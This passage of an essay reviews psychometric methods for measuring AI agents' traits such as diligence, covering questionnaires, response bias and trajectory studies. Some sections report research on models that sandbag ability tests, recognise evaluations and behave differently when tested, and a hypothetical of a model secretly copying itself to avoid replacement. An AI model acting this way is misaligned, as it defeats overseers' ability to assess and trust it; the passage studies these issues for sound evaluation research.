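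The objection applies to language models, since diligence scores and low error rates might correlate across models merely because newer models do better on both. But it is easier to answer for models than for people, because experimenters can train a model to be careless and see whether its diligence score falls. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend a similar test for safety assessments, which is to check that the assessment detects "model organisms" (models trained to show a known bad behaviour) across various scaffolds and situations. The method is imperfect because training a model to be careless may also make it less able.

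Borsboom and colleagues require more evidence than some trait claims need. A trait can be a summary of behaviour whose cause is still unknown. Cronbach and Meehl accept such summaries, at least while a concept is new. A customer can rely on such a summary when the next job resembles those in the test. Knowing the cause matters much more to a developer who wants to change the disposition, or to anyone who expects it to hold in situations very unlike the tested ones.

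### From answering questions to doing the work

Behaviour outside a test is hardest to predict when the test consists of questions about imaginary situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young find two assumptions behind such tests: that a model's written answers generalize to its behaviour inside a scaffold ("scaffold-generalization"), and that its behaviour in one real situation generalizes to another ("situation-generalization").

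They doubt scaffold-generalization because a model answering a question and a working agent differ in four ways, the first being their inputs. In one example, a questionnaire tells a model in a few lines that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent in this situation would receive a jumble of material, including messages about lunch, a cheerful email about an upgrade, a fire safety policy and a list of files. It would have to work out that anything important was happening.

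The outputs also differ. The questioned model usually picks one of the options offered, while the agent builds its own course of action out of small commands, each of which may look harmless. The interaction differs too, since a questionnaire normally ends with one answer, whereas an agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Fourth, internal processing differs because a scaffold can prompt the model to plan and consult a memory, which a short question does not. This difference has probably narrowed, since many current models reason at length before answering even a short question.

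Models' answers may still predict their actions, just as a person's answers can be informative even though filling in a form is nothing like the behaviour it asks about. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. They call their evidence preliminary and say it is still an open empirical question whether scaffold-generalization holds.

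Even when a test uses real agents, its results may not generalize to other situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe that a few trials can show that a car is safe because it will behave in much the same way elsewhere, but that nobody can assume this of an agent with a huge range of possible actions. They add that a few serious lapses are enough to change the verdict on a model's safety. An agent can skip a check in one job out of a hundred and still be diligent, but an agent that deletes a customer's files that often is not safe. A claim that a model is safe therefore needs a much larger sample of situations than a claim that it is diligent.

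### When lack of ability looks like lack of effort

Differences in ability alone can meet several of the ladder's requirements. A model that can interpret error messages will keep going after most failures, on both coding and spreadsheet tasks. A weaker model will stop sooner on both because it can't find anything else to try. The scores are repeatable, the models differ, and they keep their order across tasks. A tester might well call this difference persistence, although both models continue for as long as they can find something to try.

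An early test of social intelligence had a similar problem. In data from 1936 that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, three parts of the test correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, and with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at between 0.29 and 0.48. The scores therefore gave no reason to think that the test measured anything distinct from mental alertness. A persistence score that follows general ability this closely would likewise be no evidence of a separate trait.

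The confusion can also lower a strong model's score. If the model repairs the fault on its first attempt, it has no setback to persist through, but a tester who counts attempts will record low persistence.

One remedy is to find out first what each model can do, then measure effort only on tasks it can do. Measures of goal-directedness account for ability by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. The tester has to measure ability and effort in the same scaffold, because scaffolds change ability too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a simple scaffold that raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. A model given a better scaffold only for the effort test would appear to be trying harder.

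Reading the trajectories also helps. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching how people arrive at their answers, since a low score on a mathematics test means something different if the students mostly misread the questions. An agent that stops with three untried repairs in its notes is more likely to have low persistence than one that has tried everything it listed. The tester can also ask a stopped agent to continue. If it then succeeds, it probably already had the ability, although the instruction may have helped by revealing that the job was unfinished.

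All these remedies fail if the model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", while the tester is measuring its ability. The tester would then underestimate the model's ability and mistake its later lack of effort for the best it could do.

### When a model recognises the test

A model might check its work carefully only when it detects a test. Its scores could then be repeatable and hold up across tasks, scaffolds and methods, because every measurement would come from a test. The model would have a stable if-then profile, but the results would be useless to a customer, who would be using it outside tests. A model could also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

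Current models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

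The study also found a method effect of the kind Campbell and Fiske warned about. Every model tended to judge transcripts of real use as more realistic when a Claude model had written the replies. The identity of the replying model explained about 11% of the variance in the judgements and could change which judge looked best at spotting tests. Li and colleagues corrected for this.

A model that can recognise a test when asked about it may not notice one during a task, and if it does notice, it may not act differently. Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence on behaviour as mixed. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations to make it behave during a test as it did with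 real users. This shows that a model can learn such a habit, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

The result from Knecht and colleagues is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using any model's internal activations. If models also recognise the test in many of the runs where they don't mention it, comparing those runs with the ones where they do will understate the effect of recognition.

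How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on the claim. If every model checks its work ten percentage points more often in tests than in real use, the tests still rank the models correctly but overstate how often each one checks. If only some models react to tests, the ranking may be wrong too. A tester could look for this by giving agents the same job twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with those signs removed. Comparing test scores with records of real use is more direct, but real jobs also differ from test jobs in content, so a gap between the two may have another cause. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

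## Do models' answers to questionnaires reveal how they behave?

The easiest way to find out whether a model is diligent is to ask it. Psychologists already have questionnaires for this, many based on the Big Five, which describes personality using five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) lists the statements about conscientiousness, the trait closest to diligence, from one such questionnaire, the BFI-2. Respondents rate how strongly they agree that they are someone who "is persistent, works until the task is finished". Agreeing with other statements, such as "tends to be lazy" or "can be somewhat careless", lowers the score.

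A model can answer hundreds of questionnaire items in the time an agent needs for one long task. If the answers predicted behaviour, a customer could compare a dozen models in an afternoon.

### Evidence in favour of questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tested whether personality questionnaires answered by models meet the standards usually applied when people answer them. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 questions and one with 44, and 11 tests of related matters such as mood, aggression and values. Before each question, the model read a short self-description that it was asked to match, such as one saying that its favourite holiday was Halloween. The researchers combined 50 descriptions with five ways of introducing the question and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave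 them 1,250 simulated respondents from each model.

They first checked reliability, or whether answers to questions about the same trait rise and fall together. They then checked whether scores for the same trait matched across the two questionnaires more closely than scores for different traits, and whether the scores related to the other 11 tests as they do in people. Models without post-training mostly failed these checks. In the three Llama 2 models without it, the correlation between scores on the two questionnaires was about zero. Larger models trained to follow instructions did well, and the average correlation reached 0.90 in Google's Flan-PaLM 540B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Flan-PaLM's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with how much the simulated respondents valued achievement, which fits what psychologists find in people.

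The researchers could also steer the scores by describing a trait with adjectives such as "lazy" or "hardworking", at nine levels of intensity. Flan-PaLM's scores moved by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest levels.

So far, the evidence for the questionnaires consists of answers to other questionnaires, a weakness that Campbell and Fiske warned about. To address this, Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts under 2,250 of the steering prompts, then used software to estimate personality from the posts. The estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

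That is a high correlation, but the individuals in it are simulated people, all played by the same model. A prompt that describes someone as extremely lazy will produce lazy questionnaire answers and lazy-sounding posts because both are generated from the same description. The experiment shows that a model can play a part consistently, but not whether one model is lazier than another when neither has been given a part. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is careful about this in its abstract, which describes models as able to "mimic" human traits and limits the claim of validity to some models under specific prompts.

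### Separating a trait from a habit of agreeing

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, treating each as a single respondent with no assigned character. The models completed 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from a 300-question Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. The other 24, which 1,507 people had completed, measured willingness to take risks, some through questions and others through choices such as those between lotteries.

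The study tests for response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question. A model that agrees it is persistent may have a persistent character, or it may agree with most statements. A statement describing the opposite trait, such as "tends to be lazy", can distinguish the two, because a persistent respondent should reject it and a habitual agreer will accept it. Psychologists call statements that describe the trait forward-keyed and those that describe its opposite reverse-keyed.

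Meyer and colleagues write an answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait level, b the response bias and ε the noise in a single answer. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed question and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The noise largely cancels out over many questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3, the average answer to the forward-keyed questions is then F = θ + b, and the average answer to the reverse-keyed questions is R = 6 − θ + b. Solving these two equations gives

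θ = 3 + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − 3.

Two models that both average 4.2 on the forward-keyed questions about conscientiousness look equally conscientious on those questions alone. If the first averages 3.8 on the reverse-keyed questions, its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, close to the middle of the scale, and its bias toward agreeing is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. If the second averages 1.8 on the reverse-keyed questions, its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 1.8)/2 = 4.2 and its bias is 0.

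The same equations show what makes a whole group of respondents differ. A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, while a higher bias raises both. If trait and bias are independent, the correlation between F and R across respondents is therefore

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²),

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of the biases and the traits. Rearranging gives the share of the variance due to bias as (1 + ρ)/2. For conscientiousness, ρ was −0.74 among people, which makes the share 13%. Among models it was +0.64, so the share was 82%. Over all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models.

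Five of the models gave the same answer to every question, but leaving them out lowers the models' range only to about 78–87%. Some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so the pattern isn't just excessive agreeableness from post-training.

Like the percentages in *EigenBench*, though, these shares depend on how much the models differ. If post-training gave every model nearly the same character, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 for traits and 0.2 for bias (invented figures), the share due to bias would be 80%, although both are small. This may be part of what happened, since the models' trait scores clustered together near the midpoint. But the biases were also larger in absolute terms than people's. On an index that averages over the instruments with both kinds of question, open models scored 0.48, proprietary models 0.23 and the average person 0.09. (The last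 figure is a little flattering to people, because an average person's answers combine those of habitual agreers and disagreers, whose biases partly cancel.)

The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, are the more relevant group for anyone choosing an agent. Their typical bias matched the median person's on conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, though ten models are too few for firm conclusions. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, size made little difference.

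### Choices have the same problem

Response bias can affect tasks that require a choice, such as picking between two lotteries, as well as questions. Suppose option B is the risky lottery in one problem and the safe one in the next. A respondent who likes risk will choose B and then A, whereas one who prefers the label B will choose B both times. If B is always the risky lottery, both respondents will choose it every time, and the second will also appear to like risk.

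Meyer and colleagues found that this confusion explains nearly all the apparent reliability of the instruments. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely the answers on a scale correlate, has a maximum of 1. For the models, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments whose items all or nearly all pointed the same way, which a psychologist would normally take as strong evidence of a trait. On balanced instruments the answers hardly correlated, and on one behavioural task alpha fell to −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95 for models, compared with −0.41 for people. The relationship held when the researchers changed the order of the answer options, kept earlier questions in view, or read the model's probabilities instead of its written answer.

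The biases were fairly stable within each model, especially within one questionnaire. So the study did, in a sense, find a disposition, but it concerns how a model answers questionnaires. The study may also be weak evidence about agents, because choosing between A and B is much more like answering a questionnaire than like debugging a program, where the agent writes its own commands instead of picking a labelled option. Several of the questions, such as whether the respondent likes parties, also make little sense for a language model. Meyer and colleagues accept that better instruments might reveal traits that theirs missed.

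### Changing the order and the wording

A questionnaire score should also stay stable when the questionnaire changes in ways unrelated to the trait. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, examined this with PERSIST, a set of tests that covered 25 open models and more than two million responses. They put the questions in 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. They mostly had the models choose the most probable token at each step, so that random sampling would not add to the variation.

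Answers still varied even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, where the standard deviation of the answers to a single question exceeded 0.3 on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. A Big Five score averages about nine such questions, so its standard deviation would be only about 0.1 if the answers varied independently. But reordering the questions may push several answers in the same direction, which would make the score vary more. The researchers did not reorder the questions for people, so we can't tell how much of this variation is specific to models.

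When earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, answers varied more for the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less for the four larger ones. The larger models may simply have been staying consistent with their earlier answers. But paraphrasing made their answers vary more than reordering did.

Surprisingly, reasoning before answering made the answers less consistent, both in the Claude models tested for this purpose and in open models. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model constructs a different justification in each run and follows it to a different answer. This matters because most current agents reason at length. When the questions were rewritten to suit language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers varied about as much as before.

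Tosato and colleagues conclude that language models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Their data do not support such a broad claim, because they measured only answers to questionnaires, a limitation they acknowledge. A model's answers might vary between "agree" and "strongly agree" when asked whether it is persistent, even if it retries a failing command equally often in every run.

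### From answers to actions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compares what models report about themselves with what they do. Twelve instruction-following models answered questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then completed tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties. A word-association task measured social bias. To test honesty, the researchers compared the model's confidence in its factual answers with its accuracy, and checked whether that confidence stayed the same when the model reviewed its answers. To test sycophancy, they asked the model about a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion and let the model change its answer.

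Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, with 68% of all links in the predicted direction for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, but only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance.

The 52% figure measures how much models resemble people, not how well questionnaires predict their behaviour. If models that called themselves agreeable were always the least sycophantic, their answers would still predict sycophancy, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. The 24% figure, which bears more directly on prediction, is low but still above the 5% that chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold.

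Han and colleagues also gave models an agreeable persona, then tested how well different measurements identified the runs that had received it. In one analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had received the persona by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by about 1.03, which is no better than guessing. Similarly, a persona high in self-regulation changed the questionnaire answers without reliably changing how many cards the model turned over. One of the three wordings of the agreeable persona did have some effect on sycophancy. Still, a developer who checked a new persona with a questionnaire would conclude that it had worked when the model's choices had barely changed.

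Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, so the study may have been too hard a test for the questionnaires. Several of the same researchers responded to this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. Those questions cover a person's attitude to one specific act, the social pressure to do it, their control over it and their intention to do it. For example, a Big Five question might be whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the more specific version would be whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

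The specific questions predicted behaviour much better when the task followed in the same conversation. For honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, the model's answers correlated with its behaviour at 0.40 on average, which is within the range psychologists find between people's intentions and actions. The best Big Five correlations on the same three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. The researchers then gave the questions and the task in separate conversations, so the model could no longer see its earlier answers.

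| Behaviour | Correlation with answers, same conversation | Correlation with answers, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link between answers and behavior mostly held up for honesty, although Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional. It also held up for implicit bias, but there it was negative. The more a model's answers expressed an intention to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its word associations were.

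For sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared. The models' answers were fairly stable between the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour changed (−0.02). The questionnaire came in two versions, one built around independent judgement and the other around deferring to others when uncertain, and a model that had just read one of them tended to act on it. A safety evaluator who asks a model about sycophancy and then tests its behaviour in the same conversation may be measuring the effect of the questionnaire.

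Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall in separate conversations. For the largest Qwen model, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed personas made their answers more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it.

These correlations compare runs of the same model under different system prompts, random settings and versions of the questionnaire. They show whether a model acts more cautiously in the runs where it reports more caution, not whether cautious models report being cautious. A model with a perfectly stable disposition would produce no correlation, because neither its answers nor its behaviour would vary between runs. The relevant comparison for a claim about traits is between different models. Kocielnik and colleagues say that differences between models'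 answers do go along with differences between their behaviour, and that self-reports can therefore help in choosing a model.

### A questionnaire written for models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, tests whether models' answers match their behavior. Earlier questionnaires might have failed because they asked models about human traits, so Contreras wrote 300 questions about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with the user. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Answers within each group were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 or higher.

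To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests five times, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the same five qualities, and three language models rated all 2,500. Across models, the average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

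Noise in the human ratings can't explain such a low figure. The ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so perfectly accurate self-reports would have correlated with them at about 0.55 to 0.78, the square roots of the reliabilities. Only verbosity came near this limit, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be chance. Self-reported verbosity was also almost unrelated to the number of words a model wrote.

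Guardedness is the most instructive case because the human raters judged it more reliably than anything else. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters found it far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Across all the models, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was −0.14. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches a model to describe a helpful assistant without making its behaviour match the description.

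Response bias is probably not the main reason for this failure, because about half of the original rating-scale questions were reverse-keyed, and the final questionnaire kept both kinds of question for most of the groups. The format still mattered. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four possible responses, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the rating scales, with an average correlation of −0.07.

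On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings from the three language models but at only 0.18 with ratings from people. This difference rests on one test that barely reached significance, so it may not replicate. If it does, a developer who used language models to validate a questionnaire would find a respectable correlation that human ratings would not confirm.

These results are hard to reconcile with the suggestion that self-reports can help in choosing a model. Questions about one specific act may predict behaviour better than questions about general tendencies, or self-reports may have matched behaviour by chance in the other study's 11 models. Neither study provides direct evidence about diligence or persistence, since neither gave the models long jobs with tools. Tosato and colleagues also cite research in which self-reports did match behaviour, including work on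 habits that models had learned in further training. A model may be able to report a tendency that someone deliberately and strongly trained into it, while self-reports remain a poor guide to the subtler differences between commercial models.

### Why the behaviour could still be consistent

On this evidence, a customer should give almost no weight to a model's statement that it is persistent. The model's persistence may still be consistent, because a questionnaire can measure even stable behaviour poorly. The same distinction applies in the debate about people.

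The same studies contain some evidence that behaviour is steadier than the answers suggest. In Contreras's data, people and language models agreed reasonably well about how each model behaved (an average correlation of 0.51, and 0.63 for guardedness), so observers could see differences between models that did not appear in the models' own answers. In the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, a model's implicit bias under one combination of settings was almost the same in a separate conversation (a correlation of 0.98), while sycophancy changed with what the model had just read. On this evidence, implicit bias looks more like a trait and sycophancy more like a response to the situation, though both results come from short text exchanges.

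The next step is therefore to observe what agents do, though the lottery tasks show that behavioural tests need the same care as questionnaires. A test of diligence could include jobs that call for another check and jobs that don't, for instance because the user has already run the tests and only wants the file renamed. Suppose one agent runs the tests every time in both kinds of job. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a midpoint of 0.5, the formula for trait and bias gives it a trait score of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. An agent that checks in 90% of the jobs that need it and 20% of those that don't has a trait score of 0.85 and a bias of 0.05. The first agent does have a habit of checking, and a bank might well prefer that agent, but only the second shows any sign of diligence if diligence means doing the checking that a task calls for.

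## Do agents work in the same way on different tasks?

Developers and researchers who test agents on public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) often publish the full trajectories along with the scores. Anyone can now search hundreds of thousands of these records for habits that a model repeats across tasks.

However, nobody planned these runs as an experiment. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that earlier trajectory studies compared agents that differed in both model and scaffold. One study compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold with DeepSeek-V3 in the Prometheus scaffold, so any difference in how the agents worked could have come from either the model or the scaffold.

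Three studies from August and September 2026 address this problem. Zhao and colleagues statistically corrected for the task and the scaffold, and Song and colleagues gave every model the same tasks, instructions and tools. The third study compared repeated attempts at one task with attempts at different tasks.

### Turning trajectories into measurements

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks and sorted them into 12 types of task, such as software engineering, web browsing, office work and dialogue. They discarded trajectories that were too short to analyse and models that appeared in only one type of task. They then kept at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task type and scaffold, which left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 scaffolds.

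To measure what the agents did, the researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 947,383 steps, pick out up to three short quotations from each and label every quotation with a kind of action. The labels came from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), which sorts agents' behaviour into 10 broad actions, such as planning, reasoning, executing and evaluating, and 46 more specific ones. They counted how often each of the 10 actions occurred, which occurred in the same step, which followed which, and how early or late in the run they came. This produced 211 features. Another 107 came from a program that counts the words in categories such as pronouns, polite words and negations.

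A raw count mixes the model's habits with the demands of the job. For each feature, the researchers therefore fitted the equation

y = μ + α_task + β_scaffold + γ_model + e,

where y is the value in one run, μ the overall level, α, β and γ the average effects of the task, scaffold and model, and e whatever is left. They then subtracted the estimated task and scaffold effects. Suppose that 38% of an agent's actions in one run are planning, that this type of task usually adds 5 percentage points and that the scaffold adds 10 (invented figures). The adjusted value is 23%.

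This correction assumes that a scaffold shifts every model by the same amount. If a scaffold doubles how much one model plans but has no effect on another, the correction won't remove that difference, which can then be mistaken for a difference between the models themselves.

### What survived the filters

The researchers then applied three filters, which correspond roughly to the first three requirements for a trait claim.

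| Filter | Calculation | Minimum | Features left of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a type of task | Split each model's runs at random into two halves and correlate the halves' averages | 0.70 | 179 |
| Consistency across types of task | Correlate the models' averages on each pair of task types, then average over the pairs | 0.30 | 118 |
| Differences between models | Find the share of the adjusted variance that lies between models | 0.10 | 79 |

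Zhao and colleagues chose 0.30 for the second filter because correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed it. That threshold is easier for agents to reach, because the low correlations in humans were largely between single acts, whereas this filter compares averages over many runs. Suppose single runs of a model correlated at 0.10 on the same type of task and at only 0.04 across types. Averages of 30 runs would then correlate across types at about 0.31 and pass, although the third filter would probably remove such a weak feature. Many of the surviving features were well above 0.30. The correlation across tasks was 0.52 for the share of planning and 0.71 for use of the word "we".

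Only 31 of the 211 features based on actions survived (15%), compared with 48 of the 107 based on words (45%). This suggests that how models write is more consistent across tasks than how they work. Part of the gap may arise because some of the action features involve labels that rarely occur.

The share of actions labelled as evaluation is not among the 79 features that remained. It was the most important feature for studying diligence, because it is the closest thing in the data to checking one's work. Perhaps agents check when the task calls for it, so models don't rank in a stable order across tasks. But the labels may also be unreliable. When a human annotator labelled 56 of the same steps, the human and GPT-OSS-120B agreed about which steps contained evaluation slightly less often than expected by chance.

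The 12 types of task are also less varied than they seem. About half of the analysed trajectories come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line jobs whose tasks are spread over six of the types. A model may keep its rank between "science" and "security" only because it works on the command line in much the same way whatever the subject. To see how much the results depended on any one type, the researchers repeated the whole analysis with each type removed in turn. The main groupings of features reappeared every time, but removing the science tasks eliminated nine of the 31 action features.

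### Six factors and their names

Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six factors. The first two in the table come from actions and the other four from words.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
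| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen 3.7 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own work ("let me check") with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never" and "all" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, MiniMax M2.1 |

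Some of these factors measure less than their names suggest. A model can score high on "responsible" by writing "please" and "thanks" throughout a job and still delete the wrong file, so a high score is not a reason to trust it. The "talkative" score depends on the form of the model's sentences, not on how much it writes.

Planfulness sounds closest to diligence, but it records stated plans, not follow-through. An agent that announced at every step that it would run the tests next, and never ran them, would score well. The labelling makes the factor harder still to interpret. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.22 for planning and 0.30 over all the labels together. The human found planning in 11 of the 56 steps and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 22. If GPT-OSS-120B reacts to certain turns of phrase, planfulness is partly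 one more measure of writing style. (The human check covered only eight trajectories and one annotator, so these figures are themselves rough.)

The two action factors together account for 78% of the variation in the 31 features. This is weaker evidence of a simple underlying structure than it seems, because 20 of the features count planning or reasoning in some way, such as how often it occurs overall, early in the run, or after executing a command. Features built from the same two labels are bound to be correlated.

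Across models, planfulness correlated at 0.38 with success, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it directly helps agents succeed. The models' ages could also explain the link, because newer models are generally more capable and were also more planful (planfulness correlated at 0.42 with release date). If release date and success correlated at 0.5 (an invented figure), the correlation between planfulness and success among models of the same age would fall to about 0.22. Success may also make agents look more planful, since it is easier to state a plan when the job is going well.

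A working habit that helps one agent may not help another. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 64,380 runs by 126 combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and compared how common each habit was in the successful and failed runs of each combination. Running a test after changing the code was more common in successful runs for 50 combinations and in failed runs for 33. Successful runs had fewer errors than failed runs in 47 combinations and more in 48. A long series of steps after an error can be persistent repair in one agent and aimless repetition in another, so the number of steps is a poor measure of persistence unless someone also looks at what the agent was doing.

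Zhao and colleagues also compared the six factors with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value. Planfulness correlated at 0.12 with self-reported conscientiousness and the energetic factor at 0.07 with extraversion, while the responsible factor correlated with agreeableness at 0.20 in the wrong direction. Judging from the significance levels, about 65 models took part, so the true correlation for planfulness could be between about −0.13 and 0.35. That range includes the 0.30 typical of people, but together the results suggest that questionnaires predict behavior poorly in long jobs with tools, as they do in short text tasks.

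### How much of the behaviour belongs to the model?

The study concludes that an agent's profile "is a property of the model itself". However, a feature could pass the third filter with only 10% of its adjusted variance between models and the other 90% between runs of the same model.

A feature with a single-run reliability of 0.10 is almost useless for predicting what a model will do on a single task. If one model shows more of it than another on one task, it will do so again on the next pair of tasks only about 53% of the time. Averaging over 30 runs raises the reliability to 30 × 0.10 / (1 + 29 × 0.10), or about 0.77, by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the model with the higher average would keep its lead in the next 30 runs nearly 80% of the time, provided that the runs cover a mixture of tasks.

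Most of the surviving features exceeded the minimum. Differences between models accounted for 24% of the adjusted variance in planning and 49% in use of "we". So a user may well be right in sensing, after months of work, that one model plans aloud more than another, though they could not have told from a single afternoon.

These percentages don't compare the effect of the model with that of the situation, because the researchers removed the average effects of task and scaffold before calculating them. If those effects made up 60% of the original variance in some feature, for example, a model share of 10% of the remainder would be 4% of the original variance. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that models matter more than situations.

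Ma and colleagues compared the effects of models and scaffolds directly. They took three models that each appeared in six to eight scaffolds, and compared the differences between scaffolds with the differences among 33 models running in one scaffold. In 44 of 63 comparisons of agents with broadly similar trajectories, the scaffold explained more of the variation than the model did. The exception was long, exploratory runs, where the model explained more in 12 of 18 comparisons. This may be because a scaffold that lets an agent explore at length leaves more of the decisions to the model.

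Zhao and colleagues also write that the traits hold across scaffolds, but their three filters don't establish this. The second filter compares types of task, and none of them compares scaffolds. A trait could pass all three even if the models' ranking on it changed from one scaffold to another.

The conclusion is also limited because the researchers kept only stable features, so the stability of the resulting factors is partly due to that selection. Features that varied at random would almost never have passed, so the ones that did are still good evidence that models keep some habits across tasks. But 239 of the 318 features failed at least one check, so the findings don't show that agents behave consistently overall.

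In the published scores, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is almost one standard deviation above the average in planfulness, and the October version is almost one below it. Retraining may have changed the habit, or the two versions may have done different tasks in ways that the adjustment did not remove. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the table, once with a date and once without, with absolutist scores of −0.66 and 2.38. If both entries are the same model, retraining can't explain the gap between them, so a difference in tasks looks like a plausible explanation for the Sonnet scores too.

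### Recognising a model by its habits

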